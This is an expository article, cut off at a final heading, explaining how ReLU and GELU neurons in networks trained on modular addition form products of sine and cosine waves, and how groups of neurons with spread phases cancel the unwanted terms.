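# How MLP neurons multiply Fourier terms in networks trained on modular addition

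## What does the network have to multiply?

Modular addition is addition on numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, the modulus P. On a clock, four hours after 10 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 10 + 4 = 2 modulo 12. In general, the inputs a and b are whole numbers from 0 to P − 1, and the correct answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by P. If P = 113, then 100 + 50 = 37.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out from a trained network's weights how it computes its outputs, study modular addition because it is small enough to check on every possible input. Networks trained on it also show grokking, a long delay between fitting the training examples and answering new ones correctly, and researchers first looked inside these networks to explain that delay. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues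 (2023) analyzed one such network and proposed that it adds using sines and cosines. Most of their algorithm is visible in the weight matrices, except for the step that multiplies a wave that depends on a by a wave that depends on b.

### Numbers as points on circles

Each input, such as a, enters the network as a one-hot vector, a list of 113 numbers that are all zero except for a 1 in the position for that input's value. The network first multiplies this vector by the embedding matrix, which selects one column of the matrix. The embedding is therefore a lookup table with a separate list of 128 learned numbers for each possible input. Training can set these numbers to any values, so the network can look up any function of a alone, even a nonlinear one, instead of computing it.

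Training mostly puts circles there. Take an integer k and let w = 2πk/P. The number a then corresponds to the pair cos(wa), sin(wa), which is the point at angle wa on a circle of radius 1. Adding P to a adds 2πk to the angle, which is k full turns, so the point returns to where it started and the wrap-around needs no separate step. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares this to the hand of a clock. An ordinary clock has P = 12 and k = 1, and larger values of k move the hand further at each tick. For P = 113 and k = 14, adding 1 to a turns the hand by 14/113 of a circle, about 45 degrees.

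A list of 128 numbers can hold positions on several circles at once. Nanda and colleagues found these circles by applying a Fourier transform to the embedding matrix, which rewrites its contents as a sum of waves, one for each k. There are only 56 distinct frequencies, because k and P − k give the same waves up to a sign. Six of the 56 had a non-negligible size, and later parts of the network made significant use of five, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which are that network's key frequencies. Four more networks, trained in the same way from different random starting weights, had different key frequencies, three or four each.

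### The network of 2023

The network is a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the kind of model behind chatbots. It takes three tokens, "a", "b" and "=", and gives its answer at the "=". Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with a penalty on large weights, and tested it on the rest.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives a convenient way to picture such a model. Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream through a matrix, computes something, and adds the result back. Here the vectors have 128 entries, and there are two such layers, an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer.

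Attention moves information between tokens. The network has four attention heads. Each of them assigns a weight to every position, the weights summing to one, and adds to the "=" position a weighted average of what it reads from the others. No other part of the network brings a and b together. In the trained network the "=" token gave itself only 0.1% to 0.4% of the weight, so in practice each head divides its weight between a and b. Were that division constant, the "=" position would end up holding a plain sum, some quantity that depends on a plus some quantity that depends on b. (It does vary with the inputs, which gives attention a chance to form some products of its own.)

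The MLP layer then works on the "=" position alone. It has 512 neurons, and each does two things:

- It takes a weighted sum of the 128 numbers in the stream, plus a constant. This sum is the neuron's pre-activation.
- It applies a fixed nonlinear function to that single number. The result is the neuron's activation. The function here is ReLU, which leaves a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. Some other networks use GELU, a smoothed version of the same curve.

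An output matrix maps the 512 activations back into the residual stream, and a final matrix, the unembedding, converts the stream into 113 scores called logits, one for each candidate answer c. The network predicts the candidate with the largest logit, and the further that logit is above the rest, the more probability the network assigns to that candidate.

On this description, the logits depend on both the neurons' output and whatever the stream carried before the MLP layer. The latter bypasses the neurons through the skip connection, and if it mattered, the neurons would account for only part of the logits. When Nanda and colleagues cut the skip connection, accuracy did not change. The loss, a penalty that grows as the right answer's probability falls, rose from 2.4·10⁻⁷ to 9.12·10⁻⁷ when they set the skip connection to zero, and to 7.25·10⁻⁷ when they set it to its average. This is a threefold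 or fourfold rise, but the loss is still tiny compared with the roughly 4.7 of a network that gives all 113 answers equal probability. The same operation on the attention heads raised the loss to 24.3.

So it is a fair simplification to say that everything passes through the neurons. The output matrix and the unembedding then multiply into a single 113-by-512 matrix, the neuron-logit map. Each column lists how much one unit of one neuron's activation adds to each of the 113 logits.

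### The proposed algorithm

Nanda and colleagues call the procedure Fourier multiplication. For each key frequency it runs as follows.

1. Look up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) in the embedding.
2. Form four products, each with one factor from a and one from b, and combine them by the angle-addition identities of school trigonometry:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
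3. For every candidate c, compute
   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)
4. Add up the results of all the key frequencies to get the logit of c.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at angle zero, so the third quantity is largest when c equals a + b up to a multiple of P. Zhong and colleagues call the same procedure the Clock algorithm, and it is easiest to try on a clock face.

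For 10 + 4 with P = 12 and k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees. Ten o'clock is at 300 degrees, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.866. Four o'clock is at 120 degrees, with cosine −0.5 and sine 0.866. The product of the cosines is −0.25 and the product of the sines is −0.75, and subtracting the second from the first gives 0.5. The two mixed products are both 0.433, which add up to 0.866. These results, 0.5 and 0.866, are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock.

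The third step scores each candidate c. For c = 2 the score is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.866 × 0.866 = 1. For c = 1 and c = 3 it is 0.866, and for c = 8, on the opposite side of the clock face, it is −1. The correct answer, 2, has the highest score, but only by 0.134 over its neighbours.

With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours are much closer, so one frequency is not enough in practice. For k = 14, a candidate that is off by 8 sits almost exactly where the right answer does, because 8 × 14 = 112 is one step short of a full turn of 113 steps. It scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The nearest wrong answer scores 0.998 for every other k too, because 113 is prime and so every k spaces the 113 numbers evenly round the circle, only in a different order.

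But because the order differs, the closest rivals differ between frequencies. At k = 35 the candidate that is off by 8 scores −0.990, so adding the two waves rules it out. The candidate off by 16 scores well at both frequencies (0.994 and 0.961) but badly at k = 52, where the formula gives about −0.65. Nanda and colleagues print −0.56, apparently a slip. With all five key frequencies weighted equally, the right answer scores 5, the candidate off by 8 about 1.4, and the candidate off by 16 about 2.6. Scaling up a single wave enough would also give a wide margin, but that would take large weights, which training penalised.

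### Which steps a matrix can do

A matrix can only turn a list of numbers into weighted sums of those numbers. These computations are linear, and a researcher can read them off the weights without running the network.

The lookup in the first step is linear in the one-hot vectors, and the sum over frequencies is linear too. So is the third step. Its formula contains two products, but cos(wc) and sin(wc) don't depend on the inputs, so for a given candidate c they are constants that the neuron-logit map can store as weights. The trained network appears to do this. Nanda and colleagues approximated the whole map using only the ten cosine and sine waves in c at the five key frequencies, and the error was under 0.55% of the map's size.

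The second step is different because both factors change with the input, and a weighted sum can't replace their product. Suppose a quantity is any function of a plus any function of b. For any two values of a and two of b, its sum over the matched pairs (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂) equals its sum over the crossed pairs (a₁, b₂) and (a₂, b₁). The product cos(wa)cos(wb) doesn't have this property. On the clock face, 0 and 6 have cosines 1 and −1, so the matched pairs (0, 0) and (6, 6) sum to 2, while the crossed pairs (0, 6) and (6, 0) sum to −2. The target cos(w(a+b)) takes the same four values, so a lookup table followed by addition can't compute it, however large the table.

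*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes this requirement in terms of second-order interactions, because adding the angles of two points on the circle, unlike adding the points as vectors, is not linear in the embeddings. Zhong and colleagues likewise list multiplication as the nonlinear operation that the Clock algorithm requires. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a network that takes images as input and generates an image as the answer, so the need is not limited to networks that read numbers as tokens.

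If attention only adds, a neuron's pre-activation is a weighted sum of cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), which is one wave in a plus one wave in b. *On the geometry and topology of representations* finds that this form describes first-layer neurons well in several architectures. The layer's output must already contain the products in some form, because only the neuron-logit map comes after it, and that map can only take weighted sums of the activations.

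Nanda and colleagues say the network computes the second step "in the attention and MLP layers", and they measured the products downstream of the neurons. This leaves open how the products arise. *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model*, a set of informal reading notes on the paper, approves of the neuron-logit map analysis but notes that "this still doesn't tell us yet how a+b is computed". A ReLU neuron has no operation that multiplies one input by another. It receives a single number, in which the contributions of a and b are already added, and outputs either that number or zero.

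## How can a neuron that only adds its inputs produce a product?

The square of a sum contains a product, since (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y². A neuron that squared its pre-activation would therefore multiply the contributions of a and b, even though it receives them already added. ReLU and GELU each have a part that rises on both sides of zero, as a square does, and that part produces a rougher version of the 2xy term.

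The algebra is easiest for a neuron with the pre-activation

z = cos(wa+φ) + cos(wb+φ)

Here φ is the neuron's input phase, which is set by its weights. If the neuron has weight cos φ on cos(wa) and weight −sin φ on sin(wa), their weighted sum is cos φ cos(wa) − sin φ sin(wa) = cos(wa+φ), which is the wave in a shifted by φ. If attention is split evenly between a and b, the neuron applies the same weights to both numbers, so the two waves have the same phase. This simplified neuron has a single frequency and no bias, the constant that a real neuron may add to its weighted sum.

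### Squaring the sum

Suppose first that the neuron squares z. The result is

z² = cos²(wa+φ) + cos²(wb+φ) + 2cos(wa+φ)cos(wb+φ)

The last term is the exact product of the two waves, doubled. By the identity 2cos x cos y = cos(x+y) + cos(x−y), it equals

cos(w(a+b)+2φ) + cos(w(a−b))

The wave in a + b is what the algorithm needs, but shifted by twice the input phase φ. With φ = 0 the wave is cos(w(a+b)), and with φ = −45° it is sin(w(a+b)). Because of this shift, each neuron already produces a mixture of the two, so the network doesn't need to form four separate products and then combine them, as the written-out algorithm does.

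The rest of z² is unwanted. Replacing each squared cosine by cos²x = ½ + ½cos 2x gives the full list:

z² = 1 + cos(w(a+b)+2φ) + cos(w(a−b)) + ½cos(2wa+2φ) + ½cos(2wb+2φ)

The wave in a − b is as large as the wanted wave in a + b, and there are two other unwanted waves, one that depends only on a and one that depends only on b. A single neuron can't remove these three unwanted waves, but a group of neurons with different phases can. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) proves that squaring neurons with evenly spaced phases give the exact answer, while the same construction with ReLU leaves small errors.

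### What remains of this with ReLU

ReLU consists of two straight lines, so it is not obvious that it should share anything with a parabola. The resemblance appears when we split it into two halves:

ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2

ReLU(x) is the sum of x/2 and |x|/2, which add up to x when x is positive and cancel when x is negative. The |x|/2 term is even, meaning it stays the same when x changes sign, and the x/2 term is odd, meaning it changes sign with x. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses the same split to analyze ReLU networks.

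The odd part, z/2, equals ½cos(wa+φ) + ½cos(wb+φ). This is a function of a plus a function of b, so it contains no product, and summing it over many neurons doesn't produce one. Any product must therefore come from |z|/2.

The earlier comparison of matched and crossed pairs on the clock face confirms this. With φ = 0, the matched pairs (0, 0) and (6, 6) give z = 2 and z = −2, while the crossed pairs (0, 6) and (6, 0) both give z = 0. The even part |z|/2 therefore adds up to 2 over the matched pairs and 0 over the crossed ones, whereas a plain sum would have the same total over both.

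The product depends on the pre-activation z changing sign as the inputs vary. If a large bias kept z positive for every pair of inputs, ReLU would pass it through unchanged and the neuron would only add.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, tested the even-part argument on a network of 512 ReLU neurons without biases, trained on all 529 pairs for P = 23. They replaced ReLU with other functions without changing the weights. With |x|, x², x⁴ or even x⁸, the network still answered every pair correctly. With x the accuracy fell to 4.1% and with x³ to 3.6%, close to the 4.3% of random guessing. Since x³ is also nonlinear, its failure shows that nonlinearity alone is not enough. The trained weights work only with a function that has an even part, and the function's exact shape matters much less.

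The experiment has two limitations. The training set contained every pair, so the accuracies measure whether the weights still compute the sum, not how well the network generalises. The network also has 512 neurons, which is a lot for a modulus of 23 with only 11 distinct frequencies. With so many neurons, the unwanted terms probably cancel more easily, whatever the activation function.

### From half angles to whole angles

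The square has a short expansion, but |z| does not, so finding the wanted wave inside it takes a different route. The first step is to factor z with the identity cos x + cos y = 2cos((x−y)/2)cos((x+y)/2):

z = 2cos(w(a−b)/2) cos(w(a+b)/2+φ)

The sum of the two waves equals a product of waves in w(a−b)/2 and w(a+b)/2, but the network needs the full angle w(a+b). For odd k, adding P to a changes the sign of both factors, so their product stays the same but neither factor repeats with period P. The nonlinear function therefore has to double the angle.

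ReLU does this because clipping a wave creates harmonics, waves that oscillate a whole number of times per cycle of the original. Cutting off the negative half of a cosine gives

ReLU(cos θ) = 1/π + (1/2)cos θ + (2/3π)cos 2θ − (2/15π)cos 4θ + …

where 2/3π means 2/(3π). The term (1/2)cos θ comes from the odd part of ReLU, and all the others come from |cos θ|/2, which repeats twice per cycle and so contains only even harmonics. To check the coefficient of the second harmonic, cos 2θ, multiply the clipped wave by cos 2θ, integrate over one cycle and divide by π. The clipped wave is zero outside the range from −π/2 to π/2, and the integral of cos θ cos 2θ over that range is 2/3. The coefficient is therefore 2/(3π), or about 0.212. The 2/3 reappears in the integral with which Yip and colleagues describe a whole group of neurons. (One of their appendices prints the integrals for the two halves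 of ReLU in each other's places. The main text correctly says that the x/2 half integrates to zero.)

Now set θ = w(a+b)/2 + φ. The second harmonic becomes cos(w(a+b)+2φ), the same wave that the square produced.

The remaining factor, 2cos(w(a−b)/2), does not involve θ. When it is positive it comes out in front, because ReLU(rx) = r·ReLU(x) for any positive r. When it is negative, its size comes out and its minus sign shifts θ by half a turn, which leaves every even harmonic as it was. Both cases together give

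ReLU(z) = z/2 + |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × [2/π + (4/3π)cos(w(a+b)+2φ) − (4/15π)cos(2w(a+b)+4φ) + …]

Written in the same form, the squaring neuron's output is 2cos²(w(a−b)/2) × [1 + cos(w(a+b)+2φ)]. The ReLU neuron's output has the same structure, plus the plain sum z/2 and some higher harmonics, the largest a fifth the size of the wanted wave. In both neurons, the strength of the wanted wave depends on a − b and drops to zero when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle.

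The factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| is a wave with its negative half folded upward, and it has a similar series, 2/π + (4/3π)cos(w(a−b)) − …. Multiplying the two series gives the waves cos(w(a+b)+2φ) and cos(w(a−b)), each with the coefficient 8/(3π²), about 0.27. Their sum is the product term in the ReLU neuron's output, 0.54 × cos(wa+φ)cos(wb+φ). For the squaring neuron, the coefficient of this product is 2.

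Over all pairs of angles, the plain sum z/2 accounts for about 74% of the variation in this neuron's activation and the product for about 22%. Waves at twice the frequency in a alone and b alone account for another 2.4%, and everything else for 1.4%. A polynomial of degree 2 in the sines and cosines can therefore fit such a neuron closely, although the activation function is not quadratic anywhere. Nanda and colleagues found that such polynomials closely fit most neurons in their network.

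### An example on the clock face

When P = 12, k = 1 and φ = 0, the wanted value is cos 60° = 0.5 for every pair whose sum is 2 o'clock.

| Pair | z | z² | ReLU(z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1.732 | 3 | 1.732 |
| 2 + 0 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 3 + 11 | 0.866 | 0.75 | 0.866 |
| 4 + 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 + 9 | −0.866 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 6 + 8 | −1.5 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 7 + 7 | −1.732 | 3 | 0 |
| Average, counting both orders | 0 | 1.5 | 0.539 |

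In the row for 2 + 0, the cosines are 0.5 and 1, so z = 1.5 and z² = 2.25. Twice the product of the cosines is 1, which equals cos 60° + cos 60°, with one term for the sum of the two numbers and one for their difference. The squares of the cosines add up to the remaining 1.25. For ReLU, the odd and even parts are each 0.75.

No column contains the wanted 0.5 in every row, because each activation also depends on the difference between the two numbers. For the pairs that sum to 8 o'clock, where the wanted value is −0.5, the average of z is again 0, that of z² is 0.5, and that of ReLU(z) is 0.311. The average pre-activation therefore does not depend on the sum. The average of z² is exactly 1 plus the wanted value, which is 1.5 for 2 o'clock and 0.5 for 8 o'clock. The average of ReLU(z) is also higher for 2 o'clock, but the difference is only 0.228, compared with 1 for the square.

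In the row for 4 + 10, z is zero whatever the phase because four and ten o'clock are opposite each other, so no neuron of this kind and frequency can respond to the pair. When P is odd, two numbers are never exactly opposite, but they can come close. A network with several key frequencies can use its other frequencies for such a pair.

### GELU and odd functions

GELU multiplies x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Since Φ(x) is ½ plus an odd function, GELU splits much as ReLU does:

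GELU(x) = x/2 + x(Φ(x) − ½)

GELU's odd part is again exactly x/2, and its even part is x(Φ(x) − ½). Near zero, Φ(x) − ½ is about x/√(2π), so the even part is about x²/√(2π), or 0.4x². Far from zero, Φ(x) approaches 0 or 1, so the even part approaches |x|/2. At x = 0.5, the even part is 0.096 and the quadratic approximation gives 0.100. At x = 2, the even part is 0.954 and |x|/2 gives 1. A GELU neuron is therefore closer to the squaring neuron than a ReLU neuron is when its pre-activations are small, and behaves almost like a ReLU neuron when they are large.

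Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, trained GELU networks on modular addition with P = 113. The networks had one layer of 2,000 neurons, with no attention or biases. The training set contained 80% of the pairs, and a tenth of those had random labels. With a moderate penalty on large weights, the networks answered almost all the held-out pairs correctly. These networks have separate weights for a and b, so a neuron can shift the two waves by different angles, φ₁ and φ₂. The square then gives cos(w(a+b)+φ₁+φ₂) instead of cos(w(a+b)+2φ), and the rest of the argument is the same.

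The same study compared activation functions. Networks with x² or ReLU also generalised well, networks with tanh generalised very poorly, and networks with a linear activation could hardly fit even the training set. Wang and colleagues explain this by looking at the start of training, when the weights are small and only the first terms of the activation function's expansion around zero matter. The linear term treats a and b separately, and knowing only one of them leaves every answer equally likely, so this term provides no useful training signal and the quadratic term drives the growth of the waves. GELU has a quadratic term, but tanh does not. The expansion does not apply to ReLU, which has a corner at zero, so the explanation for ReLU has to rely on its even part, |x|/2.

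The function tanh is odd, like x³, and the cube shows what an odd function can and cannot do. Writing A for wa + φ and B for wb + φ,

(cos A + cos B)³ = cos³A + 3cos²A cos B + 3cos A cos²B + cos³B

This does contain products, but they expand into waves such as cos(2A+B) and cos(2A−B), and never into cos(A+B). The reason is general. Turning both A and B by half a circle changes the sign of z, and so of any odd function of z. But it turns A + B by a full circle and leaves cos(A+B) as it was. Over all angles, the positive and negative contributions to that wave cancel exactly. (When P is odd, no whole number corresponds to exactly half a circle, but the error this causes is negligible for a smooth function such as tanh.)

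An odd function without a bias therefore cannot give a single-frequency neuron the wave it needs. Adding a bias β solves this, because (z + β)³ contains the term 3βz². Combining several frequencies in one neuron could also solve it. The poor result for tanh therefore applies to networks built like these, and does not rule out other tanh networks learning modular addition.

### In what sense the neuron multiplies

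Doubling both inputs quadruples their product but only doubles the output of a ReLU neuron without a bias. In the row for 1 + 1 above, doubling both waves raises the product of the cosines from 0.75 to 3, while the ReLU activation rises from 1.732 to 3.464. The even part of GELU falls between the two. Doubling x from 0.25 to 0.5 multiplies it by 3.9, and doubling x from 2 to 4 multiplies it by 2.1.

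The mismatch is worse when the two waves differ in size. If the wave in a is much larger than the wave in b, then |x + y| equals |x| + y for positive x and |x| − y for negative x, except for the few inputs where x is close to zero. The wave in b is therefore multiplied by the sign of the wave in a, but not by its size. Doubling the larger wave would double a true product but leave the neuron's version almost unchanged.

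For modular addition this hardly matters, because the embedding places every number on a circle of roughly fixed radius, and only the angle varies with the input. The neuron has to respond correctly to the angles, and the output weights can correct for any constant factor. But the same neuron could not multiply numbers of arbitrary size.

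## How do groups of neurons cancel the unwanted terms?

Each logit is a weighted sum of all the activations, so the waves from many neurons add together. With suitable output weights, the wanted wave has the same phase in every neuron's contribution and grows with each neuron added. The other waves have phases spread around the circle, so they cancel.

Cosines whose angles are evenly spaced around a full circle add up to exactly zero. Cosines with random angles cancel only approximately, but the size of their sum typically grows as √N for N cosines, while N cosines with the same angle can add up to N.

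### Gromov's construction

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that achieve this in a network without attention or biases, whose neurons square their pre-activations. The network has separate input weights for a and b, and so separate input phases. A neuron's pre-activation is cos(wa+φa) + cos(wb+φb), and its output weight for candidate c is cos(wc+ψ). The input phases φa and φb are random, and the output phase follows from them by the phase-sum rule:

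ψ = φa + φb

The square has the same five terms as for a single phase φ, but now contains both phases:

z² = 1 + cos(w(a+b)+φa+φb) + cos(w(a−b)+φa−φb) + ½cos(2wa+2φa) + ½cos(2wb+2φb)

Multiplying by the output weight splits each of these waves in two. The wanted one becomes

½cos(w(a+b−c)+φa+φb−ψ) + ½cos(w(a+b+c)+φa+φb+ψ)

Under the phase-sum rule, the phases in the first half sum to zero, so every neuron contributes the same ½cos(w(a+b−c)). The table lists the nine waves that a neuron adds to the logit of c. The third column gives the phase left in each wave, and the last column gives that phase for a neuron with φa = φb = φ.

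| Angle of the wave | Size | Remaining phase, separate φa and φb | Remaining phase, shared φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w(a+b−c) | ½ | none | none |
| w(a+b+c) | ½ | 2φa + 2φb | 4φ |
| wc | 1 | φa + φb | 2φ |
| w(a−b−c) | ½ | −2φb | −2φ |
| w(a−b+c) | ½ | 2φa | 2φ |
| w(2a−c) | ¼ | φa − φb | none |
| w(2a+c) | ¼ | 3φa + φb | 4φ |
| w(2b−c) | ¼ | φb − φa | none |
| w(2b+c) | ¼ | φa + 3φb | 4φ |

If φa and φb are independent and uniformly random, every remaining phase in the third column is uniformly random too. The waves in a − b then average out, as do the waves in 2a and 2b from the squared cosines, leaving only cos(w(a+b−c)).

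The construction uses every frequency, and a wide layer contains several neurons for each frequency, with different phases. The sum of cos(w(a+b−c)) over all frequencies w is large at c = a + b and has the same small value at every other candidate c.

For N neurons, the wanted terms add up to N/2 at the right answer, while the unwanted terms typically add up to about √N. With 100 neurons, these totals are 50 and about 10. With 400 neurons, they are 200 and about 20.

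Gromov found that the same weights also work with ReLU in a wider layer and with GELU in a very wide one, though he had no analytic proof for either. The wanted wave makes up a smaller part of a ReLU neuron's activation, and by the same estimate a ReLU layer needs about 3.3 times as many neurons as a squaring layer to reach the same ratio of wanted wave to leftovers. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) found that the ReLU version for P = 97 averaged 37% accuracy with 64 neurons, 75% with 128, 98% with 256 and 99.99% with 512.

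### The phase-sum rule in trained networks

Gromov also trained such networks, with plain gradient descent and with AdamW, a common optimizer that penalizes large weights. The trained weights were periodic, and φa + φb − ψ was strongly concentrated around zero, more so with AdamW. The trained networks reached perfect accuracy at smaller widths than the construction with random phases. Gromov attributes this to training, which can adjust the individual phases so that the unwanted waves cancel better than they would by chance.

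Swaroop trained a ReLU network of 256 neurons and found 212 with clearly periodic weights. In these the rule held almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.9993 between ψ and φa + φb. The input weights were close to square waves, which jump between a positive value and an equally large negative one, rather than cosines. The phases are those of the main cosine in each square wave. ReLU multiplies such waves exactly. If x and y can each only be 1 or −1, then ReLU(x + y) is 2 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise, which equals ½(1 + x)(1 + y).

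Single-frequency weights don't prove that these networks use Gromov's formula. If ψ exceeded φa + φb by a quarter turn in every neuron, each weight vector would still contain just one frequency, but the group would output sin(w(a+b−c)), which peaks at the wrong candidate. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of squaring network in *Why Do You Grok?* and dispute that gradient descent finds Gromov's solution. They write in a footnote that this "did not seem to be the case in our experience", but give no measurements. He and colleagues say that earlier work identified single-frequency neurons without fully explaining how they combine into a correct answer.

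The phase-sum rule is stronger evidence than a single frequency, but it isn't conclusive. Swaroop also trained a network with 30% of its training labels wrong. It answered only 0.23% of the held-out pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing, yet its few strongly periodic neurons still obeyed the rule. When Swaroop kept the main frequency and phases of all 256 neurons but replaced their weights with clean waves of equal size (square waves for the inputs, cosines for the outputs), accuracy rose to 95.5%. The failed network's phases were thus nearly right for the formula, but its outputs also depended on something else.

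### What a shared phase leaves behind

When attention gives a and b equal weight, or a network without attention adds their embeddings, both waves have the same phase φ, and the phase-sum rule becomes ψ = 2φ. He et al. found this relation in their trained ReLU network for P = 23. Within each frequency, the input phases were spread almost uniformly around the circle.

With a shared phase, even perfectly uniform phases do not remove everything. As the last column of the table shows, the waves at w(2a−c) and w(2b−c) no longer carry a phase, so they add up along with the wanted wave. By the identity for a sum of two cosines, the three together are

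½cos(w(a+b−c)) + ¼cos(w(2a−c)) + ¼cos(w(2b−c)) = ½[1 + cos(w(a−b))] cos(w(a+b−c))

The factor 1 + cos(w(a−b)) equals 2cos²(w(a−b)/2), the same factor that a single squaring neuron produces, so even after averaging, the response is weak when a and b are nearly opposite. But the factor is never negative, so the right answer still gets the largest score at this frequency unless the factor is zero.

He et al. calculated the logits that squaring neurons with shared phases produce when every frequency is equally represented. Up to a common scale, the right answer gets a logit of P/2 − 1, the false peaks at 2a and 2b get P/4 − 1, and every other candidate gets −1. For 3 + 8 with P = 23, this gives 10.5 for the right answer 11, 4.75 for the false peaks at 6 and 16, and −1 for the rest. The false peaks come from the waves at w(2a−c) and w(2b−c), and they reduce the right answer's lead without changing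 which candidate has the highest logit.

The corresponding factor for a ReLU neuron, |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, doesn't contain φ either, so averaging over φ can't remove it. The average contribution per neuron is

(2/3π) |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c))

Scores with this factor are called pizza logits, after the Pizza algorithm that Zhong and colleagues found in some trained transformers. Scores without it are called clock logits.

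Separate phases turn pizza logits into clock logits. When φa and φb differ, the factor becomes |cos(w(a−b)/2 + (φa−φb)/2)|, so a pair (a, b) that gets a weak response from one neuron gets a strong one from another. If φa − φb is spread evenly over the circle, whatever the value of φa + φb, the factor averages to 2/π for every pair. The average contribution is then

(4/3π²) cos(w(a+b−c))

which no longer depends on a − b. This does not take many neurons. With five evenly spaced values of φa − φb, the average factor varies only between 0.616 and 0.647, whereas for a single value it ranges from 0 to 1. Squaring neurons need only two values, half a turn apart, to remove the dependence completely.

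### Five ReLU neurons

Pearce and colleagues, of Google's PAIR team, trained a small network with only five ReLU neurons for P = 67. They fixed the embedding so that it placed the numbers on a single circle, and trained only the neurons' input and output weights, 20 parameters in all. The network answered every pair correctly. The neurons had roughly equal weights and almost evenly spaced input phases. From one neuron to the next, the output phase changed by twice as much as the input phase.

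An idealised version has input phases φ = 2πj/5 for j = 0 to 4, which are 72 degrees apart, and output phases 2φ. The table shows its activations for two pairs on the clock face that both sum to 2 o'clock.

| Input phase | Output phase | Activation for 2 + 0 | Activation for 5 + 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 1.5 | 0 |
| 72° | 144° | 0 | 0.208 |
| 144° | 288° | 0 | 0.995 |
| 216° | 72° | 0 | 0.407 |
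| 288° | 216° | 1.287 | 0 |

The score of candidate c is the sum of the neurons' activations, each multiplied by cos(30° × c + the neuron's output phase). For 2 + 0, candidate 2 scores highest at 0.885, followed by candidate 1 at 0.776 and candidate 3 at 0.757. For 5 + 9, the neuron with phase 0 has zero activation, but three others are active, and candidate 2 again scores highest at 0.511, compared with 0.448 and 0.437 for candidates 1 and 3. All the scores for 5 + 9 are smaller than those for 2 + 0 by a factor of 1.73, the ratio of |cos(w(a−b)/2)| for the two pairs.

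Five neurons are enough because their evenly spaced phases φ cancel the largest unwanted harmonics and leave only small ones. Multiplying the n-th harmonic of the clipped wave by the output weight splits it into two waves with the remaining phases (n+2)φ and (n−2)φ. Summed over the five neurons, each wave cancels unless its multiple of φ, n + 2 or n − 2, is divisible by 5. ReLU produces only the constant (n = 0), the first harmonic and the even ones. The wanted second harmonic survives because n − 2 = 0, while the constant and the first, fourth and sixth harmonics cancel. The eighth also survives, since 8 + 2 = 10, but it is only 1/21 the size of the second. The twelfth survives at about 1/48.

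These errors can't create a false peak within the group, because every output weight is a wave of the same frequency in c, and the sum of such waves is a single wave. The errors only change that wave's height and shift its peak by at most 1.5 degrees. For P = 67, neighbouring candidates are 5.4 degrees apart, so the correct one remains closest to the peak. Once P exceeds about 118, the largest shift is more than half the distance between neighbours, so the peak can be closer to a wrong candidate.

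Three evenly spaced ReLU neurons fail because 1 + 2 = 3, so the first harmonic survives. It comes from the odd part of ReLU and is 2.4 times as large as the wanted second harmonic. Squaring neurons have no odd part, and three of them give the exact pizza-like result, with the factor 1 + cos(w(a−b)). (The proof by Pearce and colleagues assumes more than four, but three also satisfy its conditions.)

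A group of four neurons fails with either activation function. The input phases are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and doubling them gives only two output phases, 0 and 180 degrees. Every output weight is therefore cos(wc) or −cos(wc), each of which has the same value for c and −c, so 2 and 10 on the clock face would always get the same score.

Adding a sixth neuron to an evenly spaced group of five ReLU neurons would make the group worse. The fourth harmonic would survive because 4 + 2 equals the number of neurons. It would be a fifth of the size of the wanted harmonic and could shift the peak by nearly 9 degrees. With seven neurons, the largest error is only 1/48 of the size of the wanted harmonic.

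Larger networks trained from scratch show less tidy versions of the same pattern. In a 24-neuron network for P = 67, Pearce and colleagues found similar evenly spread groups of neurons for frequencies 4, 5, 7 and 26. The frequency-7 group settled into this arrangement late in training, just as the loss on held-out pairs fell after a plateau.

He and colleagues tested the effect of phase spread by constructing networks of 128 neurons that used all frequencies but only part of the circle for their phases. With phases from 0 to 0.4π, the loss was 4.82, worse than the 3.1 from giving all 23 answers equal probability. The loss fell to 0.002 for a range of 0.8π and 1.19·10⁻⁹ for 1.2π, rose to 3.54·10⁻⁷ for 1.6π, and fell to 7.41·10⁻¹⁵ for the full circle. The waves with remaining phase 2φ may explain the rise. 2φ covers 1.2 turns when the range is 1.2π and 1.6 turns when it is 1.6π, and the incomplete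 turn leaves a larger remainder in the second case.

### What theory proves

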